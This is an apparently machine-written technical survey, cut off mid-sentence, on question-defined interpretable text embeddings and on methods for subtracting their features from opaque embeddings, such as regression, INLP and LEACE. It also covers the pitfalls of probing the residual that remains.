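# What an opaque embedding still carries after question-defined features are removed

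## Embeddings, question sets and the difference between them

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines, document clustering and the retrieval systems that feed passages to chatbots all depend on embeddings. They work well, but nobody can say what any single number stands for. In the last few years, researchers have also begun to describe texts with lists of answers to ordinary-language questions, such as "Does the text mention time?" These answers account for only part of an embedding, and a small, scattered literature bears on what the rest contains.

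### What an embedding is, and why nobody can read its dimensions

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, describe the usual construction. The network cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Layer after layer then revises those vectors in the light of their neighbours. A last step, often a plain average, collapses them into one vector of fixed length, so that a search query and a ten-page document end up as lists of the same size. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, put the usual size at 768 to 4,096 numbers. To compare two texts, a program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors $e$ and $e'$:

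$$\mathrm{sim}(e,e') = \frac{e^\top e'}{|e|\,|e'|}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Training typically raises this similarity score for pairs of texts that belong together and lowers it for pairs that do not. This objective does not tie any single number in the embedding, such as the 212th, to a concept. Rotating the whole space could change every number in every embedding while leaving all the similarity scores the same. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which feeds embeddings of reasoning problems into a statistical model, therefore cautions that the coordinates represent the text jointly and that a single coordinate need not correspond to anything like difficulty.

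According to *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), a single layer of a language model may hold thousands of features of vocabulary, syntax, meaning and context, each spread over many dimensions. Any one dimension therefore mixes several meanings. *Back to the Feature* studied recordings from electrodes in the brains of people listening to a story. A naive analysis of the dimensions made different brain regions look much the same, but the similarity was an artefact of this mixing.

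An *opaque embedding* is a vector that a neural network computes from an input and whose individual dimensions have no stated meaning. As a result, readers cannot tell from a high similarity score alone whether two documents share a meaning or just use many of the same words.

### Building a representation out of questions

In a *question-defined representation*, each number is the answer to a known question, unlike the unlabelled numbers in an opaque embedding. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, which asks whether the sentence "Apple is a technology company" is about AI, sports and food. The answers yes, no and no become the vector [1, 0, 0]. Every text gets the same questions in the same order, so the third number always shows whether the text is about food.

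The method that set the pattern is QA-Emb, which Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*. They wanted to predict brain activity, recorded by fMRI while people listened to stories, from features that a neuroscientist could read. Formally, they look for the set of questions $Q$ that solves

$$\min_{Q}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i \lVert Y_i - \theta^\top v_Q(x_i)\rVert + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert$$

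where $x_i$ is a stretch of text, $v_Q(x_i)$ the vector of answers, $Y_i$ the brain response, $\theta$ the weights on the answers and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights. Searching directly through all possible yes/no questions is impractical, so QA-Emb settles for an approximation.

Benara and colleagues used six prompts to have GPT-4 write the questions. In one they asked for questions that could classify sentences from a first-person story, in another they told the model to draw on the neuroscience and psychology literature, and in another they gave it example sentences and questions already on the list and asked for complementary questions. This produced 674 questions. Two fairly small language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered every question for every ten-word window of text, and the researchers averaged their answers. Finally, they pruned the questions with a sparse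 regression called the Elastic net, which gives each question a weight and penalises the weights, driving those of redundant or uninformative questions to exactly zero.

One pruning setting left 29 questions, such as whether the sentence expresses disbelief, includes dialogue, contains a proper noun or is grammatically complex. Some duplicates remained, such as one question about whether the sentence mentions a specific location and another about whether it references one. More important for any later subtraction, pruning kept the questions that helped to predict brain scans. If an embedding strongly carries a property that leaves no trace in fMRI, pruning would drop the question about it, and removing the 29 answers from the embedding would leave that property behind. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the list, with 35 questions selected from 606.

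Sun and colleagues objected that questions written this way tend to be generic, and that the answer to many of them is yes for text after text. Their alternative, CQG-MBQA, starts by embedding a corpus of several million passages with the AnglE encoder and clustering the embeddings into 5,000 groups. For each group, a language model is given some texts from inside it, some from neighbouring groups and some from far away, and is told to write questions whose answer is yes only for the texts inside. For a group about whales and dolphins, "Does it live in water?" fails because sharks do too, and "Is it a mammal?" fails because giraffes are also mammals. "Does it navigate by echolocation?" works, and it also applies to bats, which belonged to none of the groups. A filter then tests each question on further texts and scores it by the share of yes answers inside the group minus the share outside.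 It also discards questions that nearly repeat a better one, which left 9,614 questions after filtering.

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (November 2026) applied the same method at four depths. They split the corpus into 40 clusters, split each of those into five, and continued until they had 4,996 clusters, writing questions at every level. Broad clusters produce fewer, broader questions, with 861 at the second level and 13,914 at the fourth. A separate model, which judges whether one statement implies another, links each question to a parent one level up. For example, "Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process?" goes under "Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills?" The hierarchy is meant to spare a human reader thousands of questions, but it would also suit subtraction, since one could remove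 the coarse questions first and see how much more the fine ones take away.

### Two ways of obtaining an answer

QA-Emb gets its answers from a language model that reads each text, while the hierarchical method predicts them from the text's opaque embedding. Oda and colleagues have a language model answer each question for 100 sample texts, then train a regression model to predict those answers from the samples' embeddings. For a new text, the regression model receives only the embedding, and a predicted probability above a threshold, 0.3 in the main comparison, counts as a yes. CQG-MBQA works the same way, with a frozen encoder and a small classifier for each question, and its predictions match the language model's answers 96% of the time. Predicting the answers is meant to save money. Sun and colleagues estimate that putting 10,000 questions about 8.8 million articles to GPT-4o-mini would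 cost $244,551, against about $41 for predicting the answers.

This difference affects every later result. An answer computed from an embedding cannot contain anything the embedding lacks. If the encoder gives two texts the same vector, the predicted answers for them will be the same too, however plainly the texts differ on the page. A model that reads the text can pick up things that never reached the embedding, and it can make mistakes that have nothing to do with the embedding. So a finding that questions account for most of an embedding would mean less if the answers had come out of that same embedding, because part of the overlap would be there by construction. (The restriction holds only for the encoder that produced the answers. Another encoder's embedding may well lack things that they contain.)

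A method's name may not show which kind of answer it uses. Sun and colleagues' benchmark entry QAEmb-MBQA uses questions written in the style of QA-Emb, but its answers are predicted from an embedding. One variant of *QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for medical texts, trains no answering model. It embeds both the questions and the text, then assigns a 1 to the 256 questions, out of 8,855, that lie closest to the text. A 1 therefore means that the question is relevant to the text, not that the answer is yes. For example, a clinical note stating that the patient had no adverse drug reaction could easily get a 1 for the question of whether the text describes one.

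Answers computed from an embedding are useful here only for comparison with that embedding. Any information they lose was certainly in it, so the comparison gives a first rough idea of how much the questions drop. The scores below are averages on standard benchmarks, from Sun and colleagues for general texts and from Tang and colleagues for medical ones; higher is better.

| Texts and task | Opaque embedding | Answers computed from it |
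|---|---|---|
| General, sentence similarity | 85.93 | 77.60 |
| General, clustering | 42.11 | 35.48 |
| General, retrieval | 59.80 | 32.78 |
| Medical, sentence similarity | 86.99 | 79.66 |
| Medical, clustering | 44.58 | 44.90 |
| Medical, retrieval | 49.37 | 41.10 |

When answers to yes/no questions replace an embedding, sorting texts by topic still works fairly well, and in medicine it works as well as before. Accuracy at finding the one right document declines more, which suggests that the answers leave out fine detail. But some of the loss may come from comparing 0/1 vectors by cosine rather than from missing information.

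### What is left over

The *residual* is what remains of an embedding after subtracting the part that named features can predict. *Named features* are any human-readable features, including question answers, linguistic annotations and labelled concepts.

Suppose a letting agent predicts rents from a form with boxes for a balcony, a lift and a nearby station. If the agent predicts 1,000 euros a month for a flat and the tenant pays 1,150, the residual is 150 euros, which could have several quite different explanations. The idea is the same for an embedding, but an embedding has hundreds of numbers instead of one, so its residual is a vector with as many numbers as the embedding.

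An embedding may carry a property that no question asks about. Opitz and colleagues suspect that question-based embeddings perform worse than opaque ones because it is hard to find a set of questions that works for all texts. Tang and colleagues deliberately avoid stylistic distinctions by tying their questions to a medical vocabulary, so style would stay in the residual. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, similarity scores levelled off at around 3,000 questions, so further gains would probably require a different kind of question.

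A distinction covered by the question set can remain in the residual if the questions were answered incorrectly. When Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 sets of labelled texts, the models did worst when asked whether a text was about mathematics research. They answered yes for most of the texts that were not, which came from fields such as chemistry and were full of numbers and notation. An embedding that does separate mathematics from chemistry would keep that distinction in its residual, even though the question was asked. The models in that test date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

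Wang and colleagues argue that restricting every entry to 0 or 1 greatly limits what a vector can express. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a text with a predicted probability of 0.31 gets the same answer as one with 0.99. SCRIBE avoids this by having language models rate each word in its context, from 0 to 6, on 65 properties such as colour or pleasantness. When Kolling and colleagues asked 921 people for ratings on that scale, the average was 2.67 in contexts written to weaken a property and 4.23 in contexts written to strengthen it. A yes/no answer would record a shift of that size as either a complete reversal or no change.

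If the subtraction gives each answer its own fixed weight, it misses whatever depends on answers in combination. For example, two of QA-Emb's questions ask whether a sentence includes dialogue and whether it is a command. An order that one character shouts at another gets a yes to both, and an embedding may represent such sentences in a way that the sum of the two weights does not capture. The subtraction would then miss this information because it adds the answers separately, even though the questions are adequate.

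Finally, texts have many features that no question would capture, including their exact wording. Benara and colleagues tried QA-Emb on a search task with 2,000 questions, and it scored 0.45 on a measure of how high the right document ranks. BM25, an old method that only matches words, scored 0.77. A question set could in principle include a question for each word in the language, but it would then amount to a dictionary. BM25 is not an opaque embedding, so the result shows only that wording identifies documents in ways that describable properties do not. It does not show whether embeddings keep that wording.

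Analyses of the residual aim to tell these sources apart because they have different remedies. If a question was missing, adding it should shrink the residual, and Benara and colleagues suggest having a language model write new questions from the examples with the highest prediction error. More accurate answers, graded ratings and a subtraction that allows for combinations each address one of the other sources. To find out what the residual holds, researchers can train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a property from a representation. They can also correlate the residual with *surface statistics*, which are countable properties of form such as length or punctuation rate, or have a language model describe the residual's directions in words. Each result needs careful interpretation. For example, if a probe recovers "about mathematics" from the residual, the question about mathematics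 may have been missing, or it may have been answered wrongly.

### How direct the published evidence is

Nobody appears to have published the full procedure of removing the answers to a list of yes/no questions from a general text embedding and characterising what remains. Searches up to early December 2026 found no such study, but they were not exhaustive.

The most closely related study comes from neuroscience. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) compared how well the internal vectors of the language model LLaMA2-7B and SCRIBE's 65 ratings predicted fMRI recordings from seven people. The ratings accounted for 71% of the variation in brain activity that the vectors explained, and only the vectors explained the other 29%. The ratings are graded, not yes/no, and the vectors describe words in context instead of whole texts.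 The study also compared predictions without subtracting anything from the vectors themselves, so it can't detect content that the brain recordings don't reflect. The vectors drew on at least 256 preceding words, while the ratings drew on ten tokens, so some of the 29% may come only from the longer context.

Other studies do subtract, but they remove something other than question answers. *Far from the Shallow* (2025) removes features of vocabulary, syntax and meaning from a language model's internal vectors and tests whether the rest, which it treats as reasoning, predicts electrode recordings. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) removes static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, from a model's activations and probes what remains. Those static vectors are also opaque, so the study is more useful for its method than for what it can show about named features.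 *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) uses readable features to score whether two texts share an author, then uses a neural network to predict the error in that score, so the remainder is not part of an embedding. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) addresses much the same question as Kolling and Toneva, but for models that process sound.

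Other researchers build the division into the model. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, trained a 384-number sentence embedding in which 15 aspects of meaning, including negation, get 16 numbers each and the other 144 capture whatever the aspects miss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose internal state is a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. Dropping the residual sharply reduced the model's abilities. But training shaped this *residual channel* with the concepts already in place, so it need not resemble what remains after subtracting features from an already trained embedding. Researchers have also measured what raw embeddings carry, such as how much they reveal about a text's length. Information must be in the embedding to be found in the residual, but these measurements don't show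 whether it remains after subtraction.

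## Computing the residual and checking that the features are gone

A researcher can remove the answers to a set of questions from an embedding either by predicting the embedding from the answers and keeping the prediction errors, or by finding the directions that a simple model uses to predict the answers and deleting them. The two results can differ greatly, even with only four texts and one question, and either may still carry information about the answers when a routine check finds none.

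### Keeping the errors of a regression

Take $n$ texts, each with an embedding of $d$ numbers and answers to $m$ questions. Let the rows of a matrix $E$ be the embeddings and the rows of $Q$ the answers, with every column shifted so that it averages zero. Least-squares regression picks the weights $B$ that make the squared errors as small as possible, and the residual $R$ consists of those errors:

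$$B=(Q^\top Q)^{-1}Q^\top E,\qquad R=E-QB$$

Each row of $B$ is a $d$-dimensional vector giving the shift in the embedding when one answer changes and the others stay the same. With a single yes/no question, computing the residual is equivalent to subtracting the average "yes" embedding from the embedding of each "yes" text, and the average "no" embedding from that of each "no" text. The *fraction of variance explained* is the share of the embeddings' squared variation that $QB$ reproduces, and the residual $R$ holds the rest. On the texts used for the fit, $R$ has zero covariance with every answer.

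### Deleting the directions that give the answers away

The best-known method of the other kind is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it to remove properties such as gender from word vectors. They begin by training a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights form a vector $w$, and the classifier scores each embedding by how far it extends along $w$. Multiplying every embedding by

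$$P = I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

deletes that extent, so every embedding now gets the same score and the classifier is useless. A fresh classifier with other weights may still succeed. The procedure therefore trains another one on the projected embeddings, deletes its direction as well, and goes on until no linear classifier beats guessing the commoner label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a set of static word embeddings. They took the 7,500 words that lean most towards "he", the 7,500 that lean most towards "she" and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two genders had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. A small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this because they aimed only for *linear erasure*, which means changing a representation so that no linear probe can recover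 a given feature from it. They also concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of independent directions, since it took so many to remove it.

### Four texts and one question

A made-up example suggests another reason why INLP might need many rounds. Let $q$ be the answer to "Does the text include dialogue?", with $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and let $l$ be $+1$ for a long text and $-1$ for a short one. Four texts cover the four combinations of $q$ and $l$, and an encoder gives each the embedding $(2q+l,\; q-l)$.

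| Text | Embedding | After regression | After one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, long | (3, 0) | (1, −1) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Dialogue, short | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| No dialogue, long | (−1, −2) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| No dialogue, short | (−3, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 1.5) |

Regression estimates that the answer shifts the embedding by $q(2,1)$. Subtracting this shift leaves $l(1,-1)$, which depends only on length. The squared entries of the four embeddings add up to 28 and those of the residual to 8, so the answer accounts for the other 20.

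INLP instead deletes the direction that a classifier uses to predict the answer. Adding the two coordinates gives $3q$, because length cancels out, so a classifier with weights $(1,1)$ predicts the answer perfectly. Deleting that direction leaves $(0.5q+l)(1,-1)$, which still has a correlation of about 0.45 with the answer. The correlation remains because the answer moves the embedding along $(2,1)$, and deleting $(1,1)$ removes only part of that movement. All four embeddings now lie on a single line, so the next classifier can use only that line, and deleting it turns every embedding into zeros. This also removes length, although none of the questions was about it.

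In this example the answer shifts the embedding along a single direction, yet INLP needs two rounds to remove it. Needing many rounds is therefore weak evidence that a property occupies many directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared INLP's 35 rounds on gender with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' averages. The single projection achieved comparable linear erasure and disturbed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. Applied to the four texts, it would remove the direction $(2,1)$ and leave $l(0.6,-1.2)$, which again depends only on length.

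### What Kumar and colleagues proved, and what came after

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP can do this kind of damage even in favourable conditions. They assumed that an embedding's coordinates divide cleanly into two sets, one for the concept to be removed and one for another task, and that the concept's coordinates are enough to classify every text correctly. They considered a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest texts. If the other task's coordinates also happen to separate the concept labels among those texts, giving those coordinates some weight increases that distance, so the classifier uses them even though they don't improve its accuracy.

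The first projection then mixes the two sets of coordinates, and later projections cannot separate them. In an extreme case, the first projection damages the other task and leaves the concept intact. Each further round that finds a new direction shrinks the embeddings, and enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that ignored the concept, so a sound removal method should not have changed their accuracy. In a synthetic dataset, the task was to spot number words and the concept was text length. INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, the level of chance, and did so faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. In a real dataset, the task was to recognise contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words. Accuracy again fell to chance unless contradictions and negation words were uncorrelated.

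Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic run, the original classifier had ignored text length, but by the time accuracy began to drop, changing a text's length shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25%. A researcher who saw accuracy fall after removing a concept might well have wrongly concluded that the classifier had relied on that concept.

Kumar and colleagues conjectured that any removal method built on a trained classifier would fail in similar ways. Some later methods kept the classifier and tried to limit the damage. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network and projects each embedding according to that network's gradient, which avoids using up dimensions. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, train one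 classifier for the concept and another for the task they want to protect, and keep the two at right angles. Their method preserved more task information than earlier ones on two image datasets and one text dataset. But it requires a label for whatever is worth keeping, and someone exploring a residual does not yet know what that is.

### LEACE and the zero-covariance theorem

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, dispensed with the classifier. They proved that, for an embedding $x$ and a yes/no answer $q$, three conditions are equivalent:

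$$\text{no linear probe beats a constant guess} \iff \mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{yes}]=\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{no}] \iff \mathrm{Cov}(x,q)=0$$

A linear probe's average output over the yes texts equals its output for their average embedding, and the same holds for the no texts. With a convex loss, which includes the usual ones for training probes, varying the output within a group can't bring the expected loss below the loss at the group's average output. The probe therefore does no better than if every text had its group's average embedding, and when the two averages coincide, it does no better than giving every text the same output. If the averages differ, a probe can lower its loss by using the difference. The theorem covers convex losses but not raw accuracy, so a linear cut-off may still beat always guessing the more common label when the two groups have the same average but differently shaped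 distributions.

Many transformations achieve zero covariance. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one among linear maps (with a constant shift) that changes the embeddings least:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{xq}}W(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding, $\Sigma_{xq}$ the covariance between embeddings and answers, and $W$ a rescaling that gives the embeddings equal variance in all directions, with $W^{+}$ undoing it. $P_{W\Sigma_{xq}}$ picks out the part of the rescaled embedding that correlates with the answers. For a single question with covariance vector $c$, and an embedding covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that has an inverse, the formula reduces to

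$$r(x)=x-c\,\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

In the four-text example, $c=(2,1)$ and $\Sigma^{-1}c=(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. LEACE reads the answer along $(1,1)$, as the classifier does, but subtracts it along $(2,1)$, the direction in which the embedding changes with the answer. The result is $l(1,-1)$, the same as with regression.

Regression and LEACE agree here only because the answer can be predicted perfectly from the embedding. Regression subtracts an effect calculated from the recorded answer, whereas LEACE estimates the answer from the embedding. Belrose and colleagues call the regression version "Oracle LEACE" because it needs the answers for every text, and they prove that it is the smallest change that brings the covariance to zero. Ordinary LEACE needs answers only for the texts used to fit it.

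LEACE removed far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech labels from the internal vectors of the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17. They also compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that reaches zero covariance by a cruder projection. Erasing part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Both methods removed the same labels linearly, so SAL's extra error probably comes from damage to other information. Very different residuals can therefore have zero covariance with the features, and a comparison with random directions helps to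 show how much of a change comes from the features themselves.

LEACE is still a standard method. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups it with the later SPLINCE as covariance-based erasure, and groups INLP with methods based on predicting the concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use LEACE as one of three ways to erase concepts from image classifiers, and caution that erasing one concept may in practice change the strength of others.

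### Properties that go along with an answer

In the four texts, dialogue and length are uncorrelated. In a real corpus, long texts may well contain dialogue more often. If the correlation were 0.6, regressing on the dialogue answers would also remove the part of length that those answers predict, leaving only $1-0.6^2=64\%$ of the variance due to length. No eraser can avoid this, because zero covariance with dialogue rules out any linear trace of dialogue, including the trace carried by length.

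He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a sharper version in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When an erased attribute is associated with another property, any linear score on the erased embedding that separates cases with that property from cases without it also leaks the erased attribute among cases that are alike in that property.

They showed the effect on image embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays, using LEACE to erase information about whether a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung, was present. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the erasure, a linear probe's AUROC for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The diagnosis was still in the embeddings, and LEACE had mainly made it harder for a linear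 probe to detect.

If a linear probe fails to find a property in the residual, the embedding may never have carried that property, or the subtraction may have removed it along with a related answer. Probing the original embedding first helps distinguish these cases. Conditional probing instead measures what the embedding adds to a prediction from the answers, so nothing has to be removed.

SPLINCE was meant to help by preserving the covariance with a chosen property, but He and colleagues found that linear probes trained after SPLINCE scored within 0.009 of those trained after LEACE, because both methods delete the same direction. They had more success with a variant of LEACE that erases chest-tube information separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, which brought the linear probe's score back up to 0.865. Like SPLINCE, this variant requires labels for the property to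 be preserved.

### Wrong answers

So far every answer has been correct. Suppose instead that the true answer $q$ is yes for half the texts, and that the answering model errs at the same rate $\varepsilon$ whether the truth is yes or no. The correlation between true and recorded answers is then $1-2\varepsilon$, and regression on the recorded answers removes only the square of that:

$$\text{share of the question's variance removed}=(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

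Benara and colleagues trained one small model to copy all the answers that LLaMA-3 8B gave for QA-Emb, and on new stories the copy matched the original 88.5% of the time. If we use the 11.5% disagreement as an illustrative error rate ($\varepsilon=0.115$) and assume that the correct answer is yes for half the texts, regression removes $(1-0.23)^2\approx59\%$ of the variance that the question contributes to the embedding. The other 41% stays in the apparent residual. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the 11.5% measures disagreement between two models. Few questions also split a corpus evenly. If the correct answer is yes for only one text in ten, the same error rate leaves about 66% of the variance.

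The usual check, a linear probe for the recorded answers, would miss this. It would detect no signal on the fitted texts, because the regression has set the covariance between the residual and those answers to zero. But the regression leaves $0.23q$ where the recorded answer is right and $1.77q$ where it is wrong. The sign always matches the true answer, so if this part of the embedding held nothing else, a probe trained on true labels could recover the answer for every text. The check therefore needs more accurate answers than those used in the subtraction, perhaps from people or a stronger model on a sample of texts.

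Collecting more texts makes the illusion more convincing. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied the same problem in social science, where researchers often claim that one measure predicts an outcome even after controlling for another. With large samples and only moderately reliable controls, the false positive rate approached 100% in some cases. Better answers do help. If two models erred independently at the 11.5% rate, regressing on both sets of answers would remove about 74% of a feature's variance instead of 59%, although models with similar training probably share many of their mistakes.

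### Answers in combination

Even when the answers are correct, linear removal can leave behind information that they completely determine. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the answers to two unrelated questions, each $+1$ for half the texts and $-1$ for the rest. Their product $q_1q_2$ is $+1$ when the answers agree and $-1$ when they differ. The product averages zero both among texts with $q_1=+1$ and among texts with $q_1=-1$, so its covariance with $q_1$ is zero. The same is true of $q_2$. If part of an embedding follows the product, linear removal therefore leaves that part untouched.

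The regression removes two thirds of the variance of a feature that switches on only when both answers are yes, such as an order that one character shouts at another. Adding the pairwise products to $Q$ as extra columns would remove the remaining third. The 29 questions left after QA-Emb's pruning form 406 pairs, which is manageable, but the full 674 form 226,801, not counting triples.

Regression can even create a combination that the embedding did not have. For example, if one coordinate equals $q(1+l)$, it is $2q$ for long texts and 0 for short ones. The average effect of the answer is $q$, and subtracting it leaves $q$ in the long texts and $-q$ in the short ones, where this coordinate previously carried no information about the answer. The covariance is zero because the two groups cancel, but a neural network that can tell long texts from short ones can easily recover the answer. INLP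 and LEACE cannot add information in this way because they compute their output from the embedding alone, while regression also uses each text's recorded answer.

When He and colleagues used regression to remove the chest-tube feature from their X-ray embeddings, a neural network became better at detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original embeddings, depending on the encoder.

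Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, documented the same danger in ordinary tables of data. In one demonstration, they predicted which bank customers would take up a deposit after regressing that outcome out of every feature. A decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, when it should have fallen. They then shuffled the features among customers, which destroyed any real information, and the tree scored 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it.

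Many of those features took only a few distinct values. Subtracting slightly different averages from the two groups left tiny offsets, and the tree used them to tell the groups apart. Every type of nonlinear model they tried improved on at least half of the ten benchmark datasets after this kind of removal. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a milder case, in which predictions of cognitive test scores improved slightly after sex, age and education were removed. Embedding coordinates usually have many decimal places, so tiny offsets are probably less of a risk unless someone has compressed the coordinates to small whole numbers.

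The shuffling test also applies to embeddings. A researcher can shuffle the embeddings among the texts, run the regression, and train a nonlinear probe to predict the answers. If the probe succeeds on new texts, its success must come from the subtraction itself. Passing the test is only partly reassuring, because Hamdan and colleagues built an example in which ordinary shuffling missed a leak that depended on how a feature was distributed within each group.

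### Enough texts for the number of questions

Zero covariance is guaranteed only for the texts used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues measured the gap on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, with four image encoders. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used for fitting. The fit guarantees that score, so it was no evidence about new photographs. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554 and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. The remaining squared difference between the group averages grows roughly with $d/n$, so longer embeddings need more examples.

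Regression has a similar problem when there are many questions relative to the number of texts. Even $m$ meaningless questions will explain about $m/n$ of the variance in the $n$ texts used to fit the regression. With 674 questions and 1,000 texts, they would explain about two thirds of the embedding's variance by chance. On new texts, the same weights would only add noise, and the residual would have roughly three times the variance of the original embedding. With 100,000 texts, the share explained by chance drops below 1%.

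The remedy is to fit $B$ on some texts and compute the residual only for the others, rotating the groups until every text has a residual. Fitting $B$ on all the texts before splitting them can make a probe trained on one part score below chance on the other. This happens because the covariance between the features and the residual is exactly zero over the whole collection, so a chance correlation that is positive in one part must be negative in the other.

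With many overlapping questions, people often turn to ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

$$B_\lambda=(Q^\top Q+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top E$$

A ridge penalty makes the weights more stable but, by design, leaves part of each answer's effect in the residual. For a question fitted on its own, with answers of 0 and 1, the fraction left behind is $\lambda/(np(1-p)+\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of texts, $p$ is the share of yeses and $\lambda$ is the penalty. With 10,000 texts and a penalty of 100, an evenly balanced question leaves about 4% of its effect, while a question that gets a yes from one text in a hundred leaves half. Rare topics would then look like something the questions had missed. The same caution applies to brain studies that remove features with ridge regression. Ridge also barely removes whatever distinguishes near-duplicate questions.

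Projection has a stricter limit because each independent direction it deletes removes one dimension. A 768-dimensional embedding would have only 94 dimensions left after losing an independent direction for each of QA-Emb's 674 questions. CQG-MBQA has 9,614 questions, more than even the 4,096 dimensions of a large embedding, so removing a direction for each would almost certainly leave nothing. LEACE has the same limit because it must also delete every direction that covaries with an answer.

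An empty result of this kind does not mean that the questions explain the embedding. Suppose an embedding is a single number, $q+l$. Because the answer affects its only direction, INLP and LEACE both reduce it to zero, whereas regression subtracts $q$ and leaves $l$. So when there are more questions than embedding dimensions, regression is the one of the three methods that leaves something to study, provided there are many more texts than questions.

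## Testing what the residual can still predict

We can train a probe on the residual to find out what it contains. Alternatively, conditional probing gives the probe the whole embedding along with the answers to the questions that define the removed features. With linear probes, the two approaches can give the same number, but with flexible probes, their results may contradict each other.

### Probing the residual directly

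A *residual probe* is a probe trained on the residual instead of the whole embedding, then tested on texts that were not used in the training or the subtraction.

Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, ran a similar test on molecules instead of texts. The six named features described a molecule's composition by the shares of five elements and the number of atoms. Steier regressed these features out of the embeddings that ten neural networks computed for 2,000 small molecules, then trained linear probes on the residuals to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap, an electronic property that depends partly on how the atoms are arranged. Composition alone explained about 39% of the variation in the gap. The residuals explained 8% to 53%, depending on the network.

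Much of that range came from the training objective. The residual from one architecture explained 53% of the variation when the network was trained to predict the gap itself, but only 31% when it was trained to predict total energy. Two text encoders could likewise retain quite different information after the same question-defined features are removed.

Steier also compared pairs of molecules with the same formula but different structures. Using the best network's residual, Steier correctly identified the molecule with the larger gap in 94.6% of pairs. Subtraction can't have created this accuracy, because it removes the same vector from both molecules in a pair. The same check would work for pairs of texts that get identical answers to every question.

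### Giving the probe the answers as well

Conditional probing measures how much a representation improves prediction of a property when the predictor already has the named features. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Conditional probing* to fix a flaw in an older comparison, in which researchers probed a representation and a simpler baseline separately and subtracted one score from the other.

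Suppose a representation records part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe trained only on word identity scores higher than one trained only on this representation. The older method, which compares these two scores, gives a negative result even though the representation supplies the information that word identity lacks. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline, here word identity, and another on the baseline and the representation together.

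They score both probes with a measure of *usable information*, which Xu and colleagues had proposed in 2020. It depends on a chosen family of predictors $\mathcal V$, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about a property $Y$, given a representation $R$, is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

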